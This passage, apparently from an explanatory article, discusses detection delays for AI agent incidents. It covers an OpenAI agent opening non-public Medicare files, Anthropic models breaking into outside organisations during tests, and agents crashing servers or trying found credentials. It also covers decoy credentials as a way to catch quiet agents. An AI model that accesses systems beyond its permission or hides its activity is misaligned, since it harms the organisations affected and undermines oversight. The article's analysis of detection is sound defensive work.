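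The Medicare case took much longer to notice. An OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI didn't learn of it until August, at least 44 days later (counting to 1 August).

Anthropic disclosed another set of cases on 30 July 2026, in which its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Discovery took at most about four months, and may have taken less, because a company may investigate for weeks before it publishes anything.

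The mid-September detection date for GTG-1002 is more certain than the campaign's start date, so the time between them cannot be reliably compared with that in the other cases.

### The cases that are missing

An average of these gaps would be too short, because misuse that is still undiscovered can't appear in the table. Published cases also tend to be easy to notice. The agents at OpenAI crashed a server, those at Hugging Face left thousands of failed attempts, and GTG-1002 sent a heavy stream of requests. An employee's agent that opens one confidential file with a valid login may leave a single ordinary record. Even if someone finds that record later, it will be under the employee's name, so the company may never count the case as misuse by an agent.

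In its discussion of the Hugging Face incident, SANS, a security training organisation, says the more important case to rehearse is an agent that an adversary has told to stay quiet. It expects decoy credentials to remain useful for longer than rules for known attack patterns. The July agents tried many of the credentials they found, so they might well have tried a planted one. OpenAI is now adding its own decoys but has published no results from them.

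Companies also decide which incidents to disclose. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants them to log incidents systematically. An ordinary employer whose contracted agent read the wrong files may have no reason to tell the public, and some of its customers might object if it did.

The known cases are a poor guide to how often office agents misbehave. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test with safeguards removed, and some had tasks that could not be done as intended. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to attack the surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software it uses in its products. Estimating the base rate of attacks would require counting all the agents at work as well as all the misuse.
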